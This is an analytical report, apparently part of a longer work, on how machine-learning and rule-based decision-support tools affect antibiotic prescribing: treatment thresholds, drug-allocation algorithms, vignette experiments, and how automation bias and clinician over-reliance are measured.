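A hospital that uses one threshold for everyone applies the same harm ratio to the stable patient and the patient in shock. The INSPIRE trials, for instance, used a threshold of 10%. That is lower than the median specialist's threshold in the survey by Hasegawa and colleagues, even for a patient in intensive care, but far too high for the invented patient in shock.

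The doctor who signs the order may see only "low risk" or the name of a drug. She can look up the patient's blood pressure, but she cannot tell from the screen whether the threshold accounts for it. If she assumes it does, she may give ceftriaxone to a patient for whom she would not have accepted a 4% risk had she known of it. She would then be over-relying on the advice even if the model's estimate were accurate.

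Designers sometimes justify a threshold by pointing to common practice. In *A Comparison of Different Strategies for Optimizing the Selection of Empiric Antibiotic*, a study of pneumonia in intensive care, researchers selected treatments they expected to cover at least 85% of patients. They considered this target clinically reasonable and noted that it fell within the range doctors had accepted in a survey. It allows a 15% risk of failure, which implies a harm ratio of a little under six to one. A particular doctor may not accept that risk, even if many others would.

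Doctors also differ in how much weight they give to future resistance. Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, studied 36,972 consultations for suspected urinary infection at 175 Danish general practices. They used a statistical model to separate two reasons clinics prescribed differently: how well doctors could tell who had a bacterial infection, and how they weighed the patient's illness against the harm from resistance. The clinics varied significantly in both.

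Part of the disagreement is about whose harm should count. Suppose half the harm of a needless meropenem course falls on later patients. A doctor who considers only the stable patient in front of her counts 0.5 units of harm instead of 1, and her threshold drops from 20% to about 11%. She would prescribe meropenem against the tool's advice for a patient with a 15% risk, even if she agreed with its estimate. A researcher who saw only the prescription might record this as under-reliance.

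### A thousand patients at two thresholds

The threshold also determines which mistakes doctors make when they follow the advice without checking it. Imagine a calibrated tool used for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an infection resistant to ceftriaxone. It estimates a 4% risk of resistance for 600 patients (24 resistant infections), 12% for 300 (36) and 40% for 100 (40). Suppose every doctor gives ceftriaxone to patients whose estimated risk is below the threshold and meropenem to those above it.

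| | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive meropenem | 400 | 100 |
| Needless courses of meropenem | 324 | 60 |
| Resistant infections treated with ceftriaxone | 24 | 60 |
| Total harm if an ineffective drug counts as 9 units | 540 | 600 |
| Total harm if an ineffective drug counts as 4 units | 420 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% prevents 36 ineffective treatments but adds 264 needless courses. The 10% threshold does less harm overall if one ineffective treatment is as harmful as nine needless courses, and the 20% threshold does less if it is as harmful as four.

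Most of the 24 ineffective treatments at the lower threshold do not involve automation bias, since the doctors had no better information. But suppose that 12 of the 600 low-risk patients have a letter like the woman's, and that half of them have resistant infections. Reading the letters could then prevent 6 of the 24 ineffective treatments. With a threshold of 20%, the tool also recommends ceftriaxone for the 300 patients with a 12% risk, so a letter could change the treatment of more patients.

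A tool that displays advice only on one side of the threshold creates a different danger. Suppose it recommends ceftriaxone when the risk is below the threshold and otherwise shows nothing. With a 10% threshold, the screen stays blank for 76 of the 100 resistant infections. With a 20% threshold, it stays blank for 40. A doctor makes an omission error if she takes the blank screen to mean that there is nothing to worry about and orders ceftriaxone, even though the tool has calculated a high risk. Raising the threshold reduces the number of resistant infections for which the screen is blank, but the tool then recommends ceftriaxone for more of them.

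The reverse design, which shows a warning only when the risk is high, fails the woman with the letter, as described earlier. Neither design is safe unless doctors know what a blank screen means.

### Limiting broad drugs instead of fixing a cut-off

With a fixed cut-off, the amount of meropenem a hospital uses depends on how many patients exceed it. Corbin and colleagues did the opposite in their simulation. They fixed how many times each drug could be used and let an algorithm decide which patients should receive it. The method, called linear programming, finds the allocation with the highest total predicted success:

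maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *φ*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ = 1 for each patient and Σᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ = *K*ⱼ for each drug.

Here *φ*ᵢⱼ is the model's probability that drug *j* will work for patient *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the patient receives that drug and 0 otherwise, and *K*ⱼ is the maximum number of times the hospital may use it. The first condition gives each patient exactly one option, which may be a combination of drugs. The second keeps the use of each drug within its limit.

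Suppose two patients need treatment and the limits allow one course of each drug. Ceftriaxone has a 96% chance of working for the first patient and 60% for the second, while meropenem, the broader drug, has a 99% chance for the first and 98% for the second. Meropenem should go to the second patient, who gains more from it, because that produces an expected 1.94 successes, compared with 1.59 if the first patient gets it.

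Corbin and colleagues started with the amounts of each antibiotic that doctors had used, then had the algorithm replace broader drugs with narrower ones until its coverage fell to the doctors' level. In the Stanford data, it could replace 69% of the courses of vancomycin plus piperacillin/tazobactam, one of the broadest combinations, with piperacillin/tazobactam alone. In separate simulations, it replaced 40% of piperacillin/tazobactam courses with cefazolin and 21% of ceftriaxone courses with ampicillin. For simple urinary infections in Boston, it replaced 48% of ciprofloxacin courses with trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole.

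Setting a limit on drug use also requires a value judgement. If a hospital allows 100 courses of meropenem for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the algorithm assigns them to the 100 patients with a 40% risk, as it would with a 20% threshold. If the hospital allows 400 courses, the result is the same as with a 10% threshold. Whoever sets the number of courses is also choosing how many resistant infections to leave without an effective first drug.

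The two methods give different results when resistance rises. If 150 patients rather than 100 have a 40% risk, all of them get meropenem under a fixed threshold. Under a limit of 100 courses, 50 of them get ceftriaxone instead, and about 20 of those 50 would have a resistant infection. The limit controls total use more reliably, but it makes a patient's treatment depend on who else is ill. That would be hard to explain to the patient, and hard for a doctor to check from one patient's chart.

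Two further problems make the method hard to use at the bedside. The algorithm assigned drugs to all the test patients together, while an emergency department has to treat each patient on arrival. Its objective counts every covered infection equally, so it gives no priority to a patient in shock over a stable one with the same probabilities.

### Scoring every drug

A doctor usually has more than two drugs to choose from, and they differ in ways other than breadth. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, built an algorithm in Liverpool that scores 13 antibiotics for each patient and recommends the one with the highest score. Its utility function, a formula that puts different benefits and harms on one scale, is

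*U* = *p*ₛ × (*O* + *C* + *S*).

The first term, *p*ₛ, is the probability that the drug will work against the bacterium. *O* reflects the predicted risks of side effects and of *C. difficile* infection. *C* reflects fixed features of the drug, such as its cost, whether it is specific to urinary infections, whether patients can take it by mouth, and whether it belongs to the World Health Organization's "Access" group, mostly narrower drugs that health authorities want doctors to use more. *S* adds points for drugs that staff can give into a vein, and adds more when the illness is more severe.

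To set the weights, the researchers asked 49 UK prescribers to rank 13 fictional antibiotics described only by their features, so that participants would not judge a drug by a familiar name. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the rankings. Being specific to urinary infections raised a drug's rank most, and toxicity lowered it most.

The severity term is *S* = *w* × *e*ᵃ, where *w* is the weight for an intravenous form and *a* runs from 0 for the mildest illness to 3 for the most severe. Suppose an oral drug has an 85% chance of working and earns 6 points for its other features. Its score is 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 at every severity. An intravenous drug with a 97% chance of working, 3 points for its other features and *w* = 1 scores 0.97 × (3 + *S*), which is 3.9 at the mildest level and 22.4 at the most severe. The recommendation therefore switches from the oral drug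 to the intravenous one as severity increases. At high severity, *S* makes up most of the points for an intravenous drug, and the ranking of intravenous drugs depends mainly on which is most likely to work.

Howard and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 336 emergency patients in Boston. Its choices would have worked in 83.6% of cases and the doctors' choices worked in 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The types of drug they chose differed much more. The algorithm chose an effective drug from the Access group in 75.6% of cases, and the doctors did so in 11.9%. For effective drugs with an oral form, the figures were 69% and 22.6%.

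This comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. Like the Oxfordshire simulation, it included only patients with positive cultures. Nearly half of them had no recorded diagnosis of urinary infection, so their doctors may have been treating something else. The algorithm also often chose nitrofurantoin, which the researchers suggest removing from the options when the infection may have reached the kidney, as the doctor suspects in the 71-year-old woman's case. The algorithm cannot advise against treatment, because it is designed for use after someone has decided to treat.

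Changing the weights changed the advice even though the predicted probabilities stayed the same. Gentamicin had the highest typical score with weights from intensive care specialists or surgeons, while nitrofurantoin had the highest with weights from the other specialties. Howard and colleagues see this as an advantage, since each hospital could repeat the ranking exercise with its own staff. But only five general practitioners took part, so the weights for that group are very uncertain.

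The value judgements in the Liverpool formula are explicit, so a hospital committee could examine them. But a doctor who sees only the recommended drug would not know whether nitrofurantoin came first because it was likely to work or because the prescribers in the exercise preferred oral drugs. She needs to know this to check the recommendation, because a culture result from another hospital should change *p*ₛ but has no bearing on whether a drug comes as a tablet.

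### Leaving the uncertain cases to doctors

All three methods produce a recommendation for every patient. In *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, Ribers and Ullrich make a related proposal, in which the algorithm's prediction determines the decision only when it is fairly high or fairly low. They studied Danish general practices, where doctors either prescribe at once when a patient might have a urinary infection or wait about three days for the laboratory result. The study covered whether to treat immediately, not which drug to choose.

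One simulation applied a policy with two thresholds to 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012. If the predicted probability of bacteria in the urine was 32.0% or lower, the patient would wait for the test result. If it was 60.1% or higher, the patient would receive an antibiotic immediately. Between those values, the doctor's actual decision stood. Doctors kept 52.8% of the decisions, and the policy reversed the doctor's decision in 15.0% of all consultations.

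In the simulation, antibiotic use fell by 8.1% and prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection fell by 20.3%, while the number of infected patients treated at the first visit stayed the same. When the algorithm made every decision using a single threshold of 40.5%, antibiotic use rose by 7.1% for the same number of treated infections, so the benefit depended on combining the algorithm with clinicians' decisions.

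Doctors helped because they had information that was not in the records. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treated had bacterial infections more often than untreated patients. The difference was largest in the middle of the risk range, where doctors also used urine dipsticks, a quick but imperfect test, the most. At the extremes, the doctors did worse. Of the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 27 had a bacterial infection, and of the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk, 81 did.

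Ribers and Ullrich avoided choosing a harm ratio by requiring that the policy treat as many infections as before. If it does so with fewer antibiotics, it is an improvement under any ratio. Other goals would require a judgement about the trade-off. For example, cutting antibiotic use by 20% would delay treatment for 10.8% of the infected patients whom doctors had treated at once. Although the main policy kept the total number of treated infections the same, it treated more infections in women and fewer in men and immigrants. Separate thresholds for each group would correct this, but would shrink the reduction in antibiotic use to as little as 6.1%, depending on how the researchers divided the patients.

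The thresholds also need to be updated regularly. Ribers and Ullrich chose the main pair after seeing the results for both years. When they set thresholds from 2011 data and applied them throughout 2012, the saving was substantially smaller. Updating the thresholds at least every six months restored the saving. The study included only patients whose doctors had sent urine to a laboratory, so the effect on other consultations is less certain.

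The policy's largest assumption is that, outside the middle range, doctors would follow the algorithm even when they disagree with it. On average this would improve decisions, but it would also override a doctor who had good reason to disagree, such as one who had just read a letter from another hospital. Ribers and Ullrich add that doctors might, for example, order fewer laboratory tests to keep control of the decision, or examine patients less carefully when they expect the algorithm to decide.

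Giving doctors the predictions only as information could have a quite different result from applying a fixed rule. In their study of 175 clinics, Ribers and Ullrich estimated that predictions would make prescribing more efficient but would not reduce it unless doctors also had an incentive to prescribe less. Part of the reduction under a fixed rule came from weighing the harms differently from how doctors did. Doctors may also distrust the prediction. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish general practitioners written cases, and about a third of those shown an AI prediction ignored it.

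## How a displayed probability changes antibiotic decisions in experiments

Many emergency clinicians in a 2026 US survey seem to have followed the percentage on the screen, unlike the Danish doctors who ignored the AI prediction. That survey and two British experiments used written cases, called vignettes, which let researchers show the same patient to many clinicians and randomly choose who sees the software's output. Any difference between the groups then comes from either the output or chance.

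The three experiments covered starting an antibiotic, moving a patient from a drip to tablets, and following a hospital's guideline. None of them showed clinicians a probability of resistance.

### The Advocate Health survey

In *Impact of a Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Antibiotic Prescribing*, Williams, Biskis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 474 emergency-department prescribers at Advocate Health, a US hospital system, and 224 (47.3%) completed the survey. Each worked through eight scenarios about three patients: one with burning on urination and no complications, one who was elderly and had an altered mental state, and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

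The scenarios for each patient differed in the urinalysis, a quick test for white blood cells and other signs of bacteria in the urine. The patient with burning had four scenarios, and each of the others had two. For each scenario, the researchers randomly chose whether the clinician would also see a model's probability that the urine culture would be positive. These probabilities ranged from 10.24% to 82.7%. The clinicians decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

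Seeing the probability significantly changed prescribing in four of the eight scenarios. With eight tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average. The largest difference was for the patient with ketoacidosis and a moderately abnormal urinalysis. Among clinicians who didn't see the model's output, 21.4% prescribed an antibiotic, compared with 68.5% of those shown a probability of 82.7%. If about half of the 224 clinicians saw the probability, the margin of error on that 47-point difference is roughly 12 points either way.

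The number may still have had an effect in the other four scenarios, because a comparison of groups of about 112 people can easily miss a difference of nearly 20 points. Some scenarios may also have left little room for change, since most clinicians would probably treat a patient with burning and a clearly abnormal urinalysis whatever the model showed.

Williams and colleagues conclude that clinicians' decisions moved towards the displayed probabilities. That could mean the clinicians relied on the probabilities too much or learned something useful from them.

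### Was prescribing more a mistake?

A positive urine culture may show only colonisation, which is more common in older people and in people with diabetes. Doctors usually do not treat colonisation, with exceptions such as pregnancy, because treatment does not make the patient better. The right decision depends on whether the patient has symptoms of an infection.

Williams and colleagues describe the patient only as having diabetic ketoacidosis, and mention no fever, burning when urinating or pain in the side. Infection is a common trigger of ketoacidosis, so a doctor has good reason to look for one. But ketoacidosis can itself cause vomiting and abdominal pain, which makes a kidney infection harder to recognise. Without more detail about the patient, readers can interpret the same results as either a large improvement or serious harm.

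| | Wrong decisions without the number | Wrong decisions with the number |
|---|---|---|
| If the patient needed an antibiotic | 78.6% | 31.5% |
| If the patient did not need one | 21.4% | 68.5% |

To get from the model's probability to the chance of an infection, a doctor needs a second figure, the share of similar patients with positive cultures who are actually infected. If patients with negative cultures have no infection, then

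P(infection) = P(positive culture) × P(infection, given a positive culture).

Suppose a patient has a fever and burning on urination, and 90% of positive cultures in such patients reflect an infection. If the screen shows an 82.7% chance of a positive culture, the chance of infection is 74%. For a patient with no urinary symptoms, if only 30% of positive cultures reflect an infection, the same prediction means a 25% chance. A doctor who treats at 50% or above should prescribe only for the first patient, but she will prescribe for both if she reads 82.7% as the chance of infection.

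Her threshold for prescribing may also be lower than 50%. Ketoacidosis is serious, and a doctor might reasonably treat a possible infection when its probability is 20% while looking for other causes. She would then be right to prescribe even for the patient with a 25% chance of infection, although she had misunderstood the number.

The names of such tools can encourage the misunderstanding. *Improving Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infections Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model from the same hospital system, trained on about 650,000 urinalyses with linked cultures. The model predicted culture results very accurately (AUROC 0.97), but it was not trained to predict whether a doctor would judge the patient to be infected. A clinician could fully trust its prediction of the culture result and still have good reason not to prescribe.

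The difference between a positive culture and an infection matters more for the elderly patient, whose altered mental state has many possible causes, than for the patient with burning, whose symptoms already suggest a bladder infection. Iscoe and colleagues, who developed a different emergency-department model, note that doctors both overdiagnose and underdiagnose urinary infections and that older adults may be at particular risk. Their model combines the predicted culture result with clinical notes to estimate whether the patient has an infection, which is closer to what the prescriber needs to know.

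Decisions in a survey have no consequences for a patient, and the clinicians who completed it may have been more interested in such tools than those who did not. At least anecdotally, the same behaviour occurs on hospital wards. In The Hospitalist's *AI Alerts Versus Clinical Judgment*, a hospital doctor recalls colleagues starting antibiotics because an alert suggested an infection, even though the patient's condition did not clearly support one.

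### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can give a displayed probability too much weight even when she knows exactly what it means. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain complaint have an infection. A doctor reads one patient's chart, including the urinalysis, and correctly raises her estimate to 40%. She then sees that a well-calibrated model using the same chart also gives 40%. This adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 40%.

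But she may treat the model's figure as fresh evidence. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of an infection divided by the probability of no infection. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 40% corresponds to odds of 0.67. Reading the chart therefore multiplied the odds by 2.67. If the doctor counts the model's figure as a second finding of the same strength, she multiplies by 2.67 again:

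0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 1.78.

Odds of 1.78 correspond to a probability of 1.78 / (1 + 1.78), or 64%.

If the clinician prescribes when she thinks the probability of infection is 50% or above, she now treats a patient she would otherwise have left without antibiotics. Of 100 such patients, 60 have no infection, even though the model and her own reading of the chart were both right.

Double counting also makes low probabilities look too reassuring. If the chart lowers the risk from 20% to 10% and the doctor counts the same evidence again, she arrives at slightly less than 5%. For a patient in septic shock, that error could lead her to choose the narrower drug.

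An estimate of 64% would be correct if the model's evidence were independent of the doctor's and equally strong. In practice, their evidence usually overlaps in part. A model may use years of old cultures that an emergency doctor has no time to read, while the doctor can examine the patient. A sound way to combine the two is to start with the model's figure and adjust it only for information the model did not have. For the 71-year-old woman, the doctor should adjust for the letter from the other hospital but not for age, which the model has already used. To do this, the doctor has to know what information the model used, which she can't learn from the percentage alone.

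Part of the jump in the Advocate survey might have come from clinicians counting the moderately abnormal urinalysis twice, once directly and once through the displayed probability. They could see the result, and the probability may also have reflected it if it came from a model similar to the hospital system's 2025 model, which was trained on urinalysis results.

But the model may have interpreted the urinalysis better than the clinicians did. *Improving Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infections Using Machine Learning* notes that similar models have outperformed emergency physicians at predicting positive cultures. Some clinicians may therefore have been correcting their own estimates, which had been too low. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask each clinician for a probability before and after seeing the model's. Williams and colleagues measured prescribing and confidence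 instead.

### Switching from a drip to tablets

A British experiment found a more limited response to AI advice. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied the later decision of whether a patient is ready to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Switching too early may leave the infection undertreated, while switching too late may lengthen the hospital stay and keeps the patient on a drip, which can cause a bloodstream infection.

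The researchers recruited 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals through personal networks and the email list of the British Infection Association. Twenty-six were consultants, the most senior grade of doctor, and 14 specialised in infectious diseases. Each clinician judged 12 vignettes and could always consult the patient's data and a national decision aid for switching. For each vignette, one of two groups also saw the software's recommendation.

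*AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade-press account of the study, reports that this group saw recommendations from both the AI model and a tool that applied guideline rules. The experiment therefore measured their combined effect. Clinicians could also open explanations of the AI's advice, but did so only 9% of the time.

Clinicians made similar decisions in most cases with and without the software, and took about two and a half minutes per case either way. The clearest difference came in a vignette where both tools advised against switching. Most clinicians without the software chose to switch, while most with it did not. Bolton and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50), so the odds of switching were about 87% lower with the software.

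That odds ratio almost certainly describes only this vignette, not all 12. The published odds ratio, confidence interval and test statistic all match what we would get if 15 of 21 clinicians switched without the software and 5 of 21 switched with it, or if 16 and 6 did. A confidence interval based on all 504 decisions would be much narrower.

The researchers tested each of the 12 vignettes separately, and across 12 tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 6% of the time. According to the trade-press account, the odds of switching were also lower across all 504 decisions. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the total includes the vignette with the large difference.

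In that vignette, the advice matched what the patient's real doctors had done. That does not prove the advice was right, because doctors often continue intravenous antibiotics for longer than necessary. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* reports that 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching to oral ones. The clinicians who followed the advice may have avoided a premature switch or repeated the original doctors' excessive caution.

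The clearest effect on the clinicians in the experiment was to make them switch patients less often, which is a problem for a tool meant to encourage earlier switching. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* describes a model for the same decision, and that model's predictions suggested that almost all patients were well enough to switch by the fourth day.

One possible reason is that continuing a drip feels safer, since the harm from an unnecessary extra day is hard to see. In interviews, the participants described a culture of caution. Similarly, Stanford Medicine's *Reducing IV Use* (2025) reports that doctors at Stanford accepted only 23.2% of 6,585 alerts suggesting a switch to oral treatment. Some of those refusals were probably justified, since the most common reasons were that the patient could not tolerate oral drugs or that an infection specialist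 had advised continuing the drip.

### How strong is the evidence that clinicians ignored wrong advice?

Some of the vignettes included AI recommendations that the researchers had defined as incorrect. Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians were able to identify and ignore them. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, presents this finding as a challenge to concerns about automation bias.

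The study was too small to show that automation bias was absent. With 21 clinicians in each group, a comparison on a single vignette would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. If wrong advice led 2 of the 21 clinicians to abandon a correct decision, the rate would be about 10%, within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found in earlier studies of computer advice, and this experiment would almost certainly fail to detect it. Pooling several vignettes would help, but the lack of a visible effect still would not rule out automation bias of the usual size.

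We also can't tell for certain from clinicians' own impressions whether the AI changed their decisions. Half of the participants disagreed that it had, and many of them may have been right, because most decisions were similar in the two groups. But a clinician who saw a case only with the advice could not know what she would have decided without it.

### A language model that retrieves the guideline

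The other British experiment tested Ask Eolas, software that answers clinicians' typed questions by finding relevant passages in the hospital's own guidelines and summarising them with a language model. In *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 professionals at a London teaching hospital to three groups of 15, which used PDF guidelines, an existing app or Ask Eolas.

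A prescription counted as accurate only if it matched the guideline on drug, route, dose and duration and accounted for local resistance. All 15 prescriptions in the Ask Eolas group were accurate, compared with 9 in the app group and 7 in the PDF group. The published *p* values are below 0.001, but the counts give about 0.017 for the comparison with the app and 0.002 for the comparison with the PDFs. Both differences are still unlikely to be due to chance.

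The result probably reflects easier access to instructions more than better judgement about which drug to choose. Most errors in the PDF group concerned dose or duration, and the researchers would have counted nine days of treatment as wrong if the guideline recommended ten. The software also took its answers from the same guideline that the researchers used for scoring. A clinician who copied a correct answer from the software without reading the guideline would score the same as one who checked it. The experiment therefore cannot measure over-reliance, even though participants had to make their own decision before seeing the software's answer.

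The value of showing clinicians a confidence score is unclear. A preliminary conference abstract by Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, from October 2025, describes 60 clinicians using a version of the system with visible confidence scores. The 2026 paper reports on 45 clinicians and states that the system would have benefited from such a score. It suggests that clinicians could follow recommendations scoring 80 or above without further review. If the score were wrong for a particular patient, clinicians following that rule would skip the review that might catch the error.

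Participants using Ask Eolas rated their confidence in their prescriptions at a median of 94 out of 100, compared with 68 for the app and 72 for the PDFs. Their confidence was justified, because all their prescriptions matched the guideline. But clinicians can also become more confident after wrong advice, so higher confidence doesn't show that prescribing has improved. The same problem affects a completed Taiwanese trial of software that predicts resistance from a laboratory analysis of the bacteria. Its primary outcome was how confident physicians felt about their prescribing, according to ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024).

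### Why the results differ

The next table compares the three experiments.

| | Williams and colleagues | Bolton and colleagues | Waldock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 224 US emergency prescribers | 42 UK clinicians, a third of them infection specialists | 45 professionals at one London hospital |
| Decision | Whether to prescribe an antibiotic | Whether to switch from a drip to tablets | What to prescribe under the guideline |
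| Software output | Probability of a positive culture | Recommendations from an AI model and a rule-based tool | Written answer with links to the guideline |
| Deliberately wrong advice | None described | In some vignettes | None described |
| Main result | Prescribing changed in 4 of 8 scenarios | Most decisions similar, with a clear shift in one vignette | All 15 prescriptions matched the guideline |

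The results of Williams and colleagues and Bolton and colleagues are closer than they first appear. In the vignette with the clearest change, the share of British clinicians who switched fell by about 48 percentage points, almost the same size as the 47-point rise in prescribing for the patient with ketoacidosis. The Advocate survey had about five times as many people in each comparison, so it could also detect smaller effects. Some British vignettes may have had effects of 20 or 30 points that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

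The form of the advice may still matter. A recommendation not to switch specifies an action, so a clinician who disagrees knows that she is rejecting it. In Bolton and colleagues' study, clinicians described looking further into a case when the advice differed from their own view. A clinician given a percentage must work out what it measures and how high it must be to justify treatment. A high number may change her mind without her noticing that it conflicted with her view. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither showed some clinicians a number and others a recommendation for the same patient.

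The tasks also differed in how much the software could help. An emergency clinician deciding about the patient with ketoacidosis had to interpret an ambiguous urinalysis while the culture result was still days away. The British clinicians were judging patients already on treatment and could check the advice against a national decision aid. Many of them also had specialist knowledge of infection, so they probably depended less on the software. The 228 critical care physicians in a larger sepsis experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), also had relevant expertise, and AI advice made no significant difference to the quality of their decisions about managing patients' circulation. However, the advice tended to be worse than the physicians' own choices.

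Including wrong advice in an experiment could itself change how clinicians respond, because someone who spots one obviously bad recommendation may distrust others she would otherwise have accepted. In a hospital, a tool might give good advice for weeks before its first serious error, and by then she may have stopped checking. Researchers outside antibiotic prescribing have examined wrong advice more directly. In a US experiment summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website, clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure saw systematically biased AI predictions.

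## Whether clinicians check advice that is wrong

Hospitals usually leave the final choice of antibiotic to a doctor, who is supposed to notice when the software is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. To measure how well clinicians review advice, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong and a way to tell whether the clinician checked it, but hospital records rarely provide either.

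### Why an acceptance rate proves little

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. One clinician checks them all and accepts only the 90 correct ones. Another checks none and accepts 90 at random, so on average she accepts 81 of the correct recommendations and 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Acceptance rate | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who accepts only correct advice | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
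| Clinician who accepts 90 at random | 90% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

The acceptance rate is the same for both. The middle column measures over-reliance and the last column measures under-reliance, and a researcher can calculate them only by knowing which recommendations were wrong. Like acceptance rates, counts of overrides, such as those from the INSPIRE trials, can't measure either one on their own.

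An acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the tool influenced anyone, because the rate includes doctors who would have ordered the same drug anyway. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that common measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is and isn't useful to clinicians. In the example, the tool would have been useless to the first clinician if she had already chosen the same 90 drugs.

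### Measures that separate checking from agreement

The most direct way to test whether clinicians check advice is to give them deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it. In ordinary use, a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases gives only about 10 wrong recommendations in 500 prescriptions, and nobody may know which ones they are. Inserting known errors solves both problems, but it makes errors far more common than in real life, and participants may become suspicious.

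Researchers can also ask clinicians to decide both before and after seeing the advice, which shows how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But someone who has already committed to an answer may think harder about the case, or defend that answer, in ways a busy doctor would not.

When the decision is a number, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

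Suppose a doctor thinks the 71-year-old woman has a 30% risk of a resistant infection, sees the model's estimate of 4%, and settles on 17%. The weight of advice is (17 − 30) / (4 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor fully adopted it. The weight is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice, and undefined if the doctor's initial estimate matches it.

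*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice from others an average weight of about 0.3. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with help from AI, the average was 0.54. No single weight is right for every case, because 0.5 is too low for a model that is much more accurate than the doctor and too high for a model that lacks the information in a letter the patient is carrying.

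Two doctors can also give the advice the same weight and only one of them change the prescription. With a threshold of 20%, the doctor who moves from 30% to 17% switches from meropenem to ceftriaxone. A colleague who started at 12% would move to 8% and order ceftriaxone either way.

Finally, software can log which records a clinician opened and for how long. This is the only one of these measures that records checking directly, though a log can't show whether the clinician took in what was on the page.

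### How often students followed a false alert

The most detailed experiment on prescribing is nearly a decade old and used simple alerts, not machine learning. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student ordered drugs for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

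In three of the scenarios, the software correctly showed an alert when the student ordered the unsafe drug. In three others, it showed nothing for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one. The remaining three had no decision support, and the students knew this. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, including directly from an alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check alerts against the reference.

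The students followed most of the false alerts anyway. In the table, a commission error is leaving out a safe drug because of a false alert, and an omission error is ordering an unsafe drug that the software failed to flag.

| Scenario | Left out the safe drug, no support | Left out the safe drug, wrong support | Ordered the unsafe drug, no support | Ordered the unsafe drug, correct support | Ordered the unsafe drug, wrong support |
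|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.3% | 69.2% | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 6.0% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 12.5% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the commission errors as 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7%. These are percentage-point increases over the scenarios without support, so the total share of students who left out the safe drug was higher. Because so few students left it out when they had no support, the false alert accounts for nearly all of these errors.

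The software accounts for a smaller part of the omission errors. Students ordered the unsafe drug in 49.1% of scenarios without support and in 77.8% with wrong support, so the missing alert added about 29 percentage points to an already high failure rate.

The students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without support, 132 with correct support and 597 with wrong support, in about the same number of scenarios each time. On these counts, the software would reduce total errors if it were wrong in fewer than about 40% of scenarios. This calculation treats every error as equally harmful and assumes that students would behave the same way with a more accurate system. But Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly reliable automation made people worse at noticing its failures.

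The students were prone to under-reliance as well as over-reliance. They ordered the unsafe drug in 8.3% of scenarios despite a correct warning, often explaining that the patient already took it or needed it for a particular condition.

Neither interruptions nor complexity made a clear difference to automation bias. Complex scenarios had eight drugs instead of three and 17 pieces of information instead of six. But without support, students missed the unsafe drug about as often in the complex scenarios as in the simple ones, so the extra information may not have made the task much harder. The interruption was a single dose calculation, and the half-finished order was still on the screen afterward. A doctor on a busy ward might have to leave an order to treat another patient, and this experiment provides little evidence about how well she would check the order when she came back.

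### Opening the reference and still getting it wrong

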